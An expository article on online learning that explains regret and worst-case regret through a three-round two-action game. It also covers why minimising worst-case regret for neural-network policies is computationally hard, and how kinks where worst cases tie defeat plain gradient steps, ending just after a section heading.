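# Training neural networks to minimise worst-case regret: why the objective is hard to optimise and how smooth surrogate losses replace it

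## Regret, worst-case regret and a three-round example

Regret measures how well a person or program made a series of decisions. It is the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice, picked with hindsight and held fixed throughout. If an investor moves money between two funds for a year and ends up with 300 euros less than if she had left everything in the better fund, her regret is 300 euros. The idea comes from statisticians and game theorists of the 1950s. It is now the standard measure of performance in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrive one round at a time and the learner has to act before seeing the next item.

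Researchers developed most low-regret methods by writing down a rule and then proving a bound on its regret. A newer approach is to train a neural network to have small regret in every environment, including the least favourable. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, did this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The largest regret is hard to minimise directly, so they minimised a smooth substitute, the regret-loss, which averages the regrets of sampled cases and gives larger regrets more weight. Judging such a substitute requires exact definitions of regret and worst-case regret, and a game small enough to solve by hand helps.

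### Definitions

A learner chooses among d actions in each of T rounds. In round t it assigns a probability πₜ(a) to each action a. The environment then assigns each action a loss between 0 and 1, and the learner sees all d losses. (In the harder bandit problem, it sees only the loss of the action it took.) The vector ℓₜ contains the losses of round t, and the list ℓ of all T vectors is the *loss sequence*. A *policy* π is a rule that turns the losses seen so far into the next set of probabilities. Its expected loss in round t is ⟨ℓₜ, πₜ⟩, the sum over actions of probability times loss.

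The *regret* of policy π on loss sequence ℓ is

R(π, ℓ) = Σₜ ⟨ℓₜ, πₜ⟩ − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a).

The action that attains the minimum is the *comparator*. Regret can be negative, since a policy that switches at the right moments may beat every fixed action. The *worst-case regret* of a policy is its largest regret over all allowed loss sequences, and the *minimax regret* is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve:

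W(π) = max over ℓ of R(π, ℓ),  V(T) = min over π of W(π).

A policy is *no-regret* if W(π)/T tends to zero as T grows. Its average loss per round then approaches the comparator's or falls below it, although W(π) itself may still grow without limit.

The literature often describes the maximum in terms of an *adversary* who chooses the losses to make regret large. Watching the learner and reacting gives the adversary no advantage in this setting, because the learner's probabilities depend only on past losses. The adversary could therefore have fixed in advance any sequence of losses that its reactions would produce.

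### Two standard policies

*Follow-the-leader* puts all its probability on the action with the lowest total loss so far. It works well when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but fails badly against an alternating sequence. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, give the standard construction: two actions, losses that alternate between them, and a fixed rule for breaking ties. Follow-the-leader loses in all T rounds, while each fixed action loses in about half of them, so regret is at least T/2. Breaking ties with a coin reduces regret to about T/4, which is still proportional to T.

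*Follow-the-regularised-leader*, or FTRL, adds a penalty that keeps the probabilities spread out. With Lₜ(a) for the total loss of action a after t rounds, the entropy version chooses the π that minimises

Σₐ Lₜ(a) π(a) + (1/η) Σₐ π(a) log π(a).

Setting the derivative to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one gives a softmax of minus η times the summed past losses:

πₜ₊₁(a) = exp(−η Lₜ(a)) / Σ_b exp(−η Lₜ(b)).

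This rule is also called Hedge, exponential weights or multiplicative weights. A very large η turns it into follow-the-leader, while with η near zero its choices barely depend on past rounds. With η of order 1/√T, its worst-case regret is at most √((T/2) ln d), so it is no-regret.

### The three-round game

The example has two actions and three rounds. In each round one action loses 1 and the other loses 0, so each of the eight possible loss sequences is a string such as 112, which means that action 1 loses in the first two rounds and action 2 in the third. A policy that treats the two actions alike plays each with probability 1/2 at a tie. Otherwise one action is behind, meaning it has lost more often. Let q be the probability that the policy puts on an action one loss behind, and r the probability on an action two losses behind. These two numbers describe the policy completely.

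Four strings start with a loss on action 1. The other four are their mirror images and have the same regrets.

| Loss sequence | Expected loss, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Comparator's total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.5 | q | r | 0 | 0.5 + q + r |
| 112 | 0.5 | q | 1 − r | 1 | 0.5 + q − r |
| 121 | 0.5 | 1 − q | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − q |
| 122 | 0.5 | 1 − q | 0.5 | 1 | 1 − q |

Considering only these strings does not change the minimax regret. Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella (2022), in *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts*, explain that with two actions an adversary cannot force more regret by using fractional losses or rounds in which both actions lose the same amount. A round of equal losses raises the learner's total and the comparator's total by the same amount, so regret does not change.

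The table shows a conflict. Raising q makes the policy slower to abandon an action that has just lost. This helps if the losses are about to swing the other way (121, 122) and hurts if they keep falling on the same action (111). Here is how several policies fare:

| Policy | q | r | Regret on 111 | On 112 | On 121 and 122 | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always back the action behind | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
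| Always 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| FTRL, η = 1.29 | 0.215 | 0.070 | 0.785 | 0.645 | 0.785 | 0.75 | 0.785 |
| Minimax policy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Even with η = 1.29, the best choice for this game, FTRL does slightly worse than the minimax policy. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2014) proved in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* that the optimal two-action policy is not an exponential-weights policy for any η, or even a mixture of several such policies, so the gap is not due to the small size of this game.

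### What a worst-case guarantee buys

Every row of the table has the same average regret when all eight strings are equally likely, even though the largest regret is 0.75 for the minimax policy and 2.5 for the one that backs the loser. A network trained to lower average regret on such sequences would therefore receive no training signal.

Under other distributions, average regret does differ between policies, but it favours those that fit the chosen distribution. Suppose action 1 loses each round with probability 0.9. Follow-the-leader then has average regret 0.59 and the minimax policy 0.75. Anyone confident of the 0.9 should prefer follow-the-leader, but they risk a regret of 1 if they are wrong. The minimax policy has the same regret on every string, so no string gives it a lower one. Koolen (2011) proved in *Combining strategies efficiently* that this holds for two-action games of any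 length.

Minimising worst-case loss instead of worst-case regret gives a poor policy here. If a fair coin decides which action loses, every policy has expected loss 1.5 over three rounds, so no policy can keep its largest loss below 1.5. The only policy that attains this figure plays 1/2 in every round. It loses 1.5 even on 111, where a learner that responded to past losses would have moved to action 2. The minimax-regret policy loses 0.75 on 111 and 1.75 on the other three strings in the table. This is 0.25 more than the constant policy on the three strings where every fixed action also does badly, but 0.75 less on 111, where one action is plainly good. Regret distinguishes these cases because it subtracts the comparator's loss.

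The practical argument for minimising worst-case regret is that it needs no model of the environment. In *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006) describe small regret on arbitrary sequences as a robustness requirement, meaning that the learner does nearly as well as the best option in its class even when its assumptions about the environment are wrong. Those assumptions are hardest to get right when the losses respond to what the learner does, as in repeated games, where the other players adapt. If every player in such a game is no-regret, their long-run pattern of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no player would gain by committing to one fixed action instead.

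Minimising worst-case regret is not always the right aim. When data are plentiful and conditions are stable, the drawbacks of a guarantee against sequences that never occur may outweigh its benefits.

### The smallest worst-case regret

From the regret formulas, the largest regret in the three-round game is the greater of 0.5 + q + r and 1 − q. The minimax policy has r = 0, which lowers the first expression without changing the second, and q = 0.25, where both equal 0.75.

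Backward induction gives the same answer without assuming a policy of this form, and it extends to any number of rounds. Start at the end of the game and enter minus the comparator's total loss as the value of each complete string: 0 for 111, and −1 for 112, 121 and 122. Now step back one round. Let A be the value of the position that follows if action 1 loses, and B the value if action 2 loses. A policy with probability p on action 1 faces p + A in one case and 1 − p + B in the other. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

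p = (1 + B − A)/2, with value (1 + A + B)/2.

This p always lies between 0 and 1 because changing one loss in a string changes the comparator's total by at most 1, so A and B differ by at most 1.

Applied to the example, the recursion runs as follows:

- After 11, A = 0 and B = −1. The value is 0 and p = 0, so r = 0.
- After 12, A and B are both −1. The value is −0.5 and p = 0.5.
- After a single loss on action 1, A = 0 and B = −0.5. The value is 0.25 and p = 0.25, so q = 0.25.
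- At the start, A and B are both 0.25 by symmetry. The value is 0.75 and p = 0.5.

Each step back averages the two later values and adds one half. Over T rounds this comes to T/2 minus the average, over all strings, of the comparator's total loss. Let S be the number of losses on action 1 minus the number on action 2. Under fair coin flips S is a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down by one in each round. The comparator's total is (T − |S|)/2, and the T/2 cancels:

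V(T) = ½ E|S|.

The minimax regret is half the expected distance of a fair random walk from zero. After three rounds, the walk is 3 steps from zero with probability 1/4 and 1 step away with probability 3/4, so the expected distance is 1.5 and the minimax regret is 0.75.

The coin flips also give a short proof that no policy can do better. Against a fair coin every policy has expected loss T/2, so its average regret is exactly ½ E|S|, and its largest regret cannot be below its average. Koolen remarks that this seems odd at first. An adversary would seem to need both to be unpredictable to the learner and to leave one action looking good in hindsight. Pure randomness is the best it can do, because over a finite game one of the actions comes out ahead by luck.

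Gravin and colleagues give two other ways to understand the result. First, against the coin, expected regret grows only in rounds that begin with a tie. In such a round the learner loses 1/2 on average while the lower of the two actions' totals does not change. In any other round, the learner's loss and the lower total both rise by 1/2 on average. The three-round game has a tie before round 1 for certain and before round 3 with probability 1/2, so the expected number of ties is 1.5 and the expected regret is half of that, again 0.75. Second, the optimal policy plays each action with the probability that it would finish ahead if a fair coin decided all the remaining losses. An action one loss behind with two rounds left finishes ahead only if the other action loses both, so q = 1/4. An action two losses behind with one round left cannot catch up, so r = 0.

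The solution follows from a more general theorem that the information theorist Thomas Cover proved in the mid-1960s. The version in Sridharan's lecture slides concerns any target that sets a number of mistakes for each binary string and moves by at most 1 when one bit changes. A randomised predictor can meet such a target on every string if and only if the target averages at least T/2 over all strings. If the target is the comparator's total plus a constant, the smallest feasible constant is therefore ½ E|S|. *On prediction of individual sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1999) extended the random-walk formula to arbitrary sets of comparators whose predictions do not depend on the past.

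For long games ½ E|S| approaches √(T/(2π)), or about 0.399√T. Koolen shows that the exact value always lies between √((T − 1)/(2π)) and √((T + 1)/(2π)), so the approximation is good even for short games. At T = 100 the exact value is 3.98 and the approximation is 3.99. The general bound for FTRL with two actions is 0.589√T, or 5.9 at T = 100, and Greenstreet and colleagues note that with a fixed or decreasing η, FTRL can come arbitrarily close to that bound in long games. Both policies are no-regret, but FTRL can have almost 50% more regret than necessary, so a trained network that only matches FTRL has not reached the optimum of the two-action game.

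Exact solutions become scarce as the number of actions grows. For d actions, Gravin and colleagues computed the optimal adversary with a dynamic program whose size grows as T^d. They found that with four or more actions, the optimal adversary does not always have a simple description.

### The training problem

A neural network can take the place of the hand-written policy. It reads the loss vectors of past rounds and outputs probabilities for the next one, and its parameters θ determine how. Writing R(θ, ℓ) for the regret of the resulting policy, the training problem that Park and colleagues start from is

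minimise over θ the maximum over ℓ of R(θ, ℓ).

This objective requires no examples of correct actions, because regret can be calculated from the losses alone. If the network class contains a no-regret policy, an exact minimiser has worst-case regret no larger than that policy's, so it is also no-regret. The same form of objective applies to other settings if loss sequences are replaced with another kind of environment, such as bandit problems with unknown rewards.

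In the three-round game, θ can be the pair (q, r), and the inner maximum is the largest of eight regrets, one for each loss sequence. The solution is q = 0.25 and r = 0, where all eight sequences have regret exactly 0.75, so there is no single worst case for a training step to reduce.

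## Why finding the worst case is computationally hard

The training problem contains two searches. The inner search is for the loss sequence on which a given network has the largest regret, and the outer search is for the network whose largest regret is smallest. In the three-round game, both can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, but for a transformer playing a hundred rounds, no known efficient method is guaranteed to solve either.

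### The worst sequence for a fixed network

For fixed parameters θ, if the network ignored the past and played the same probabilities in every round, its total loss would be linear in the losses, and the worst sequence would be easy to find. The search is hard because the network learns from earlier losses. Its probabilities in round t depend on all of them, so each loss affects regret both in its own round and through every later decision it changes. One of these effects can raise regret while the other lowers it. Regret is then not a concave function of the loss sequence and can have several local maxima.

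The three-round game shows this when FTRL uses η = 1.1 instead of the optimal 1.29. Regret is then 0.849 on 111, 0.650 on 112, and 0.750 on both 121 and 122, so 111 is the worst case. Suppose a search that can use fractional losses starts at 121 and tries moving a small amount δ of the round-2 loss from action 2 to action 1.

- In round 2 the learner's loss falls by 0.5δ, because it has probability 0.75 on action 2 and 0.25 on action 1. The comparator, action 2, saves the whole δ. Regret rises by 0.5δ.
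- Before round 3 the two actions are no longer tied. The learner has shifted probability away from action 1, so it loses less when action 1 loses again. Regret falls by ηδ/2, or 0.55δ.

The net effect is a small drop in regret, from 0.750 at 121 to 0.741, before it climbs to 0.849 at 111. Gradient ascent only takes steps that increase regret, so it stays at 121 and returns 0.750, about 12% below the true worst case. Any sequence a search finds gives a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a weak search makes a network look safer than it is.

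Checking every sequence is impractical because even binary losses on two actions give 2 to the power T sequences, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred rounds. Checking them all might still miss the worst case. Greenstreet and colleagues' argument that binary sequences are enough applies to the minimax regret, but a particular network may do worst on fractional losses. For example, it might perform badly only after a loss of exactly 0.37.

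No efficient method can estimate worst-case regret for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. To see why, consider a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. The first n rounds encode an assignment, with variable i true if action 1 loses in round i. A network can be built to play 1/2 in these rounds and then evaluate the formula. If the formula is true, the network plays action 1 in the remaining 4n rounds. If it is false, the network starts FTRL afresh. When some assignment satisfies the formula, the adversary can enter it and then make action 1 lose every time, for a regret of at least 3.5n. When no assignment does, regret on binary losses is at most 0.5n plus a term of order √n. Even a rough estimate of worst-case regret would therefore show whether the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to decide. This construction is only weak evidence about networks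 produced by ordinary training, which are not deliberately built to evaluate a formula.

Planning against an ordinary learner can also be hard, although the known theorems concern a planner who maximises her own payoff rather than the learner's regret. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, considered a planner who knows that her opponent uses Hedge and plans T moves ahead. They proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within cT of the best plan's payoff, for some constant c > 0. The proof encodes a travelling-salesman problem in the game. They also note that planning is easy when the learning rate is zero, because the learner does not adapt. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extended the result to a wide class of learners that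 give little probability to any action that has fallen far behind. Their result holds even if the planner may randomise.

These theorems are about general-sum games, in which the planner's gain need not be the learner's loss. In zero-sum games, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis found that the planner can do nearly optimally with a greedy rule that picks, in each round, the action that does best against the learner's current probabilities. The planner's total payoff then falls short of the maximum by no more than the learner's regret bound.

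That approximates the largest *loss* well but is useless for the largest *regret*, because the permitted error is as big as the regret itself. Against FTRL with η = 1.1, the greedy rule assigns the loss to whichever action has more probability, which produces 121, 122 or a mirror image of one of them, all with regret 0.750. The learner loses 1.75 on these strings and only 0.849 on 111, but 111 has the larger regret because the comparator loses nothing there.

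### The role of the comparator

Regret contains a minimum over actions, which looks like a third optimisation nested inside the other two. Park and colleagues mention this minimum among the reasons why derivatives of the worst-case objective are hard to compute. When the learner chooses from a short list of actions, however, the minimum causes little trouble. Minus a minimum is a maximum, so it merges with the adversary's own:

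max over ℓ of R(θ, ℓ) = max over a, max over ℓ of Σₜ (⟨ℓₜ, πₜ⟩ − ℓₜ(a)).

The adversary in effect chooses the comparator together with the losses, so the inner problem splits into d searches, one per action. In a training step on a given sequence, the comparator's total loss does not depend on θ, so the gradient of regret with respect to θ is the gradient of the learner's loss. The comparator affects training by determining which sequences count as bad.

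Regret is slow to compute when the comparator, the best choice in hindsight, takes a long computation to find. In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions change the state of its environment, and the comparator is the best policy for that environment. Dynamic programming finds this policy in a small, fully known environment. A large environment may need a separate training run, and the adversary's search may need one for every environment it checks. If a run stops short of the best policy, the computed regret is too low.

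### Easy planning problems that become hard

Operations research has precise results on regret when the comparator takes a lot of computation to find. In a typical problem, a planner must choose a route knowing only an interval of possible travel times for each road. The comparator is the fastest route under the actual travel times, and the planner wants to minimise the worst-case regret. Unlike the network, the planner sees none of the actual values before choosing, so the difficulty does not come from adaptation.

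For a given route, the adversary's problem is easy. The worst costs put every road on the route at the top of its interval and every other road at the bottom, and one shortest-path calculation then finds the comparator. Choosing the route that minimises worst-case regret is hard. Grüne, Orlin and Wulf (2026), in *Linear Objective Problems*, list the shortest-path and spanning-tree problems among those that can be solved in polynomial time when costs are known but are NP-hard under min-max regret with intervals. The minimum-cut problem remains solvable in polynomial time. For spanning trees, *Compromise Solutions for Robust Combinatorial Optimization with Variable-Sized Uncertainty* (2016) cites a proof that the regret version is NP-hard even if every interval is [0, 1].

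The inner problem, finding the worst costs for a given plan, is already hard in linear programming, where plans may contain fractional amounts. The adversary sets a high cost wherever the plan uses more of an item than its rival does, and a low cost wherever it uses less. This makes regret a convex function of the rival plan, and maximising a convex function under many linear constraints is hard in general. Averbakh and Lebedev proved in *On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (2005) that the whole problem is strongly NP-hard. The difficulty must come from the inner problem, because the outer problem is convex and an efficient way to find the worst costs would make the whole problem efficiently solvable.

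Some problems, such as the knapsack and travelling-salesman problems, are NP-hard even without regret. Grüne and colleagues proved that the regret versions of more than 50 of these problems are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick test?" Here x is the plan, and y combines a set of costs with a rival plan. Under standard assumptions, no integer programme of polynomial size can express such a problem, so the usual solvers for large NP-hard planning problems cannot solve it directly.

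| Problem with interval costs | Best plan for known costs | Largest regret of a given plan | Plan with smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Shortest path, spanning tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Linear programme | Polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Knapsack, travelling salesman | NP-hard | NP-hard | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Adding a second stage of decisions can make a problem harder. Suppose a planner buys some roads now and completes the route once she knows the remaining costs. *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (2020) proves that even computing the largest regret of a given first purchase is NP-hard, although the same two-stage problem with known costs reduces to one shortest-path calculation.

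Randomisation can make the problem easier, which is relevant to networks that output probabilities. In *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Mastin, Jaillet and Chin let the planner choose a probability distribution over plans. The adversary knows the distribution but not which plan will be drawn from it. If a problem with yes-or-no choices can be solved in polynomial time, then so can this randomised regret version, provided that the costs lie in intervals or come from a finite list of scenarios. Expected regret is linear in the probabilities, so the task becomes a linear programme. It may have exponentially many constraints, but the algorithm for the original problem can find any that are violated. Mastin and colleagues also proved that if costs can vary together within a general convex set, even computing the largest expected regret of a given distribution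 is NP-hard.

These results are relevant to uncertain Markov decision processes, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which each action has a cost and moves the agent to a new state with some probability. The route problem on a road network is the special case where every action has a certain outcome, so finding the deterministic policy with the smallest worst-case regret is also NP-hard when costs lie in intervals. A randomised policy avoids this difficulty on a road network with independent intervals. The theorem of Mastin and colleagues does not extend to uncertain transition probabilities, which can change both the states the agent reaches and the costs it incurs.

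### The search over parameters

The outer problem in online learning can be written as a convex problem, but a very large one. A policy can be represented as a table with one probability for each possible history. Regret is linear in these probabilities, so minimising the largest regret is a linear programme. With binary losses on two actions, the programme has 2ᵀ − 1 probabilities and 2ᵀ constraints, so three rounds require seven probabilities and twenty require about a million. A network replaces the table with a manageable number of parameters, but regret is not convex in them. The training objective is then neither convex in θ nor concave in ℓ.

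Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, studied general smooth objectives with this lack of structure. They looked for a pair of choices from which neither the minimiser nor the maximiser can gain by moving alone. Such a pair may not exist. Their simplest example without one is (x − y)², where x minimises, y maximises and both lie between 0 and 1. They proved that deciding whether even an approximate pair exists is NP-hard.

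This target differs from the aim of regret training, which is only to find the x that minimises the worst case. Under mild conditions, such an x always exists. In the example it is x = 1/2, where the largest value of (x − y)² is 1/4, reached at both y = 0 and y = 1. No pair is stable, however, because when y is at either end, moving x towards it reduces (x − y)². The NP-hardness theorem therefore does not establish how hard it is to find the best x.

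Daskalakis and colleagues also considered a local version, in which neither side can gain much by a small move. If the permitted moves are small enough, an approximate solution always exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. They also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that an algorithm that learns about the objective only by querying its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of four quantities: the dimension, the inverse of the error, how fast the function can change, and how fast its gradient can change. Approximate local *minimisation* needs only a number of queries proportional to smoothness divided by error.

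Their proof relied on constraints that tied the two players' choices together, whereas in online learning θ doesn't restrict which losses the adversary can choose. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and showed PPAD-hardness even for bilinear objectives, but still used such constraints. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player chooses freely from its own cube. The set of allowed loss sequences is also a cube.

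This makes the theory a closer match for regret training, but the hard functions are artificial, built to encode other problems, and nobody has shown that a transformer's regret is among them. A local solution would also be of limited use, since its loss sequence is only a local worst case, like 121 in the example above. The theorems do help explain why alternating gradient steps on θ and ℓ can cycle. Ordinary gradient descent has a quantity that keeps falling, and Bernasconi and Castiglioni interpret their result as evidence that alternating descent and ascent has no equivalent. They also point to many algorithms with polynomial rates for objectives that are non-convex for the minimiser but concave for the maximiser, so the lack of concavity in ℓ matters more than the lack of convexity in θ.

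### What Kirschner and colleagues show

Park and colleagues cite *Regret Minimization via Saddle Point Optimization* (2024), by Kirschner, Chandak and colleagues, for the difficulty of minimising the largest regret directly. That paper calls direct minimisation intractable "except in superficially simple problems". Its reason, given in one sentence without a theorem, is that the search runs over an exponentially large space of adaptive policies, which is the problem of the giant table. A network of fixed size avoids the table but has a non-convex objective, so the citation supports the general warning better than it explains why regret-loss training is hard.

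The main contribution of Kirschner and colleagues is a way round direct minimisation. Their learner knows a class of possible environments and gathers information through its decisions. In each round it does the following:

1. It estimates the true environment from the data so far.
2. It solves a small game for this round alone. The learner chooses a distribution over decisions, and the adversary chooses a distribution over alternative environments so as to make the learner's expected regret large.
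3. It draws a decision from its distribution and adds what it observes to the data.

In the second step, the adversary can choose only environments that are hard to tell apart from the estimate, on average over the decisions the learner is likely to take. If the true environment meets this constraint, the solution of the game limits the regret. If it doesn't, the learner's observations will soon correct the estimate.

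The one-round game is far smaller than the full problem. With finitely many environments, it can be solved as a series of linear programmes, one for each trial value of a single multiplier. For linear bandits, where rewards are linear in d unknown numbers, it becomes a series of convex programmes whose size depends on the number of decisions. Regret over n rounds is then at most of order d√n, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. The resulting policy matches the minimax regret in its rate of growth but need not attain the exact minimum.

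### Cases with exact solutions

*A small state.* With binary losses on two actions, FTRL's next move depends only on S, the number of losses on action 1 minus the number on action 2. Let pₜ(S) be its probability on action 1 in round t, and let Uₜ(S) be the most that the adversary can still add to regret from that round on. Then

Uₜ(S) = max{ pₜ(S) + Uₜ₊₁(S + 1), 1 − pₜ(S) + Uₜ₊₁(S − 1) },

which is the backward induction of the three-round game, from the same final values, with the learner's probabilities held fixed. For T = 100 it visits 5,050 positions instead of 10³⁰ sequences. Assos and colleagues mention similar successes in their planning problem, where others found efficient algorithms for games with two actions per player and for learners with a small memory. A transformer reads the whole list of past losses, so two histories with the same totals may lead to different decisions, and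 the positions cannot be merged.

If the adversary chooses from a short list of k environments, the inner problem takes only k evaluations. For the planning problems above, where regret is never negative, Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten show in *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems* that the plan with the lowest average cost has a worst-case regret at most k times the minimum. Because its regrets are non-negative, the largest is at most their sum, which is k times their average. This plan also has the smallest average regret, which is at most the minimum worst-case regret. With 2ᵀ loss sequences in place of k scenarios, the factor becomes 2ᵀ, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

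*Optimized Projection-Free Algorithms for Online Learning* (Weibel, Koolen and colleagues, 2025) computes exact worst-case regrets for online Frank–Wolfe methods, which choose points in a convex set using a subroutine that minimises linear functions over it. The adversary may choose the set, its dimension and any convex losses with bounded slope, yet finding the worst case is a convex problem. It is enough to consider linear losses, because replacing a loss with its tangent at the chosen point leaves the algorithm's observations unchanged and cannot reduce regret. The algorithm's points are linear combinations of earlier vectors, so regret depends only on the inner products between vectors. Regret is linear in a matrix of these products, and a standard solver can find the global maximum. Fixing the dimension would limit the rank of the matrix and make the problem non-convex.

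Weibel and colleagues used this method to evaluate games of up to 100 rounds and to design a new variant of the algorithm, cutting the constant in its regret bound from 8 to 1.74. Choosing the parameters to minimise the exact worst case again gave them a problem that is NP-hard in general. They dropped some constraints on the adversary that had made no difference in their numerical tests, which gave a convex problem whose solution still provides a valid upper bound on regret. This reformulation does not work for a transformer, because its decisions are not linear combinations of the losses it has seen.

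## Why the maximum has no usable gradient where worst cases tie

Even when the worst loss sequence is known, a training step must still move θ in a direction that lowers the worst-case regret f(θ), the maximum of R(θ, ℓ) over loss sequences ℓ. If one sequence is clearly the worst, the gradient of its regret gives that direction. Where several sequences tie, f generally has a kink and no gradient, and a step that lowers one of the tied regrets may raise another.

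### Danskin's theorem

A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s gives the derivative of a maximum. For worst-case regret, its conditions are:

- The set of allowed loss sequences is closed and bounded.
- R(θ, ℓ) is continuous, and for each ℓ it is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇R(θ, ℓ), taken with respect to θ, is continuous in θ and ℓ together.

Let M(θ) be the set of sequences that attain the maximum at θ. The theorem states that f has a derivative in every direction h, and that this derivative is the largest among the maximisers:

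f′(θ; h) = max over ℓ in M(θ) of ⟨h, ∇R(θ, ℓ)⟩.

The derivative is one-sided. It is the rate at which f changes when θ moves a short way along h, and the opposite direction, −h, has its own derivative.

If M(θ) contains a single sequence ℓ*, then f is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇R(θ, ℓ*). A training program can then hold ℓ* fixed when computing the gradient, because any shift in the worst sequence as θ changes has no first-order effect on the maximum.

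Regret training can satisfy these conditions. Park and colleagues assume bounded losses, and if each loss lies between 0 and 1, the possible losses over T rounds form a closed cube. The minimum inside the regret formula does not affect differentiability in θ, because it does not involve θ. Softmax attention and smooth activation functions make the gradient continuous. ReLU, a common activation function, violates the differentiability condition because it has a corner at zero.

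### How training produces ties

In the three-round game, the policy that always plays 1/2 has q = r = 0.5. Its regret is 1.5 on 111 and 0.5 on 112, 121 and 122. Gradient steps on 111 lower q and r by equal amounts, so regret on 111 falls twice as fast as regret on 121 rises, until both equal 0.833 at q = r = 1/6. Training has then reached a tie, but the worst-case regret is still above its minimum of 0.75.

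Ties cause a problem only when the tied sequences have different gradients. The strings 111 and 222 always tie, and so do 121 and 122, but these ties are harmless because the gradients within each pair are also equal.

Worst cases normally tie at the best policy. If f had a single worst sequence at its minimum, the gradient of that sequence's regret would be zero. This is unlikely, because a network can usually do slightly better on one known sequence by giving more probability to its comparator. Several regrets therefore have to tie, with gradients that point in conflicting directions. The minimax policy is the extreme case, since its regret is equal on every sequence.

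Training moves θ towards points where f has no gradient, even though, under Danskin's conditions, these points take up zero volume in parameter space and a θ picked at random almost certainly has a gradient. A step of ordinary size can also raise the worst-case regret when two cases nearly tie. At q = 0.2 and r = 0.09, regret is 0.80 on 121 and 0.79 on 111, so 121 and its equivalents are the only worst cases. Raising q by less than 0.01 lowers the worst-case regret, but raising it by more pushes regret on 111 above the original 0.80.

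### A kink in one parameter

FTRL has one parameter in this game, η, with q = sigmoid(−η) and r = sigmoid(−2η), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Raising η lowers regret on 111 and raises it on 121. The two regret curves cross at FTRL's best setting, η ≈ 1.295, where their slopes are about −0.30 for 111 and +0.17 for 121.

Gradient descent with a fixed step size α = 0.5, using the slope of whichever sequence is worst at each step, moves from η = 1.2 to 1.365, 1.284, 1.435, 1.358 and 1.276, and then η increases again. It takes one long step up for about every two short steps down and never settles. On a smooth function, the slope shrinks near the minimum, and the steps shrink with it. Here the slope's magnitude is always at least 0.15, so only a smaller α can shorten the steps. Near the crossing, the worst-case regret can exceed its minimum by about 0.30 × 0.17 × α, or 0.05α.

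Although f has no gradient at 1.295, we can identify this point as the minimum because a weighted average of the two slopes is zero, with weight 0.36 on the slope for 111 and 0.64 on the slope for 121. With more parameters, the test is whether some weighted average of the tied gradients is the zero vector. If so, no direction lowers all the tied regrets at a positive rate.

### Two gradients that conflict

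If q and r can vary separately, the regrets are 0.5 + q + r on 111 and 1 − q on 121. At q = 0.2 and r = 0.1 both are 0.8, while 112 has only 0.6. In the coordinates (q, r), the gradient is (1, 1) for 111 and (−1, 0) for 121. Danskin's formula gives the following rates of change per unit of the direction vector:

| Direction in (q, r) | Rate for 111 | Rate for 121 | Rate for worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
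| Against the gradient of 111: (−1, −1) | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| Against the gradient of 121: (1, 0) | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Combined: (0.2, −0.4) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Stepping against either gradient alone raises the worst-case regret, however small the step. Stepping against the shortest vector in the gradients' *convex hull* lowers both regrets. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the gradients, with non-negative weights that sum to one. With weight w on the gradient for 111, the average is (2w − 1, w), and its squared length is 5w² − 4w + 1. This is smallest at w = 0.4, where the average is (−0.2, 0.4), so the step goes in the direction (0.2, −0.4).

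The method works for any finite set of tied gradients. If v is the shortest vector in their convex hull, every tied gradient g satisfies ⟨v, g⟩ ≥ |v|², so a small move along −v lowers every tied regret at a rate of at least |v|². No direction lowers the maximum faster per unit distance. If v is zero, the point meets the test for a minimum.

In the example, a step of 0.25 times the combined direction reaches the minimax policy, q = 0.25 and r = 0. At that point, regret on 112 has risen to 0.75 and joined the tie, and its gradient is (1, −1). The average gradient is zero with weights of 1/4 on 111, 1/4 on 112 and a total of 1/2 on 121 and 122, which are the strings' probabilities under the fair-coin adversary.

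### A mistaken corollary in adversarial training

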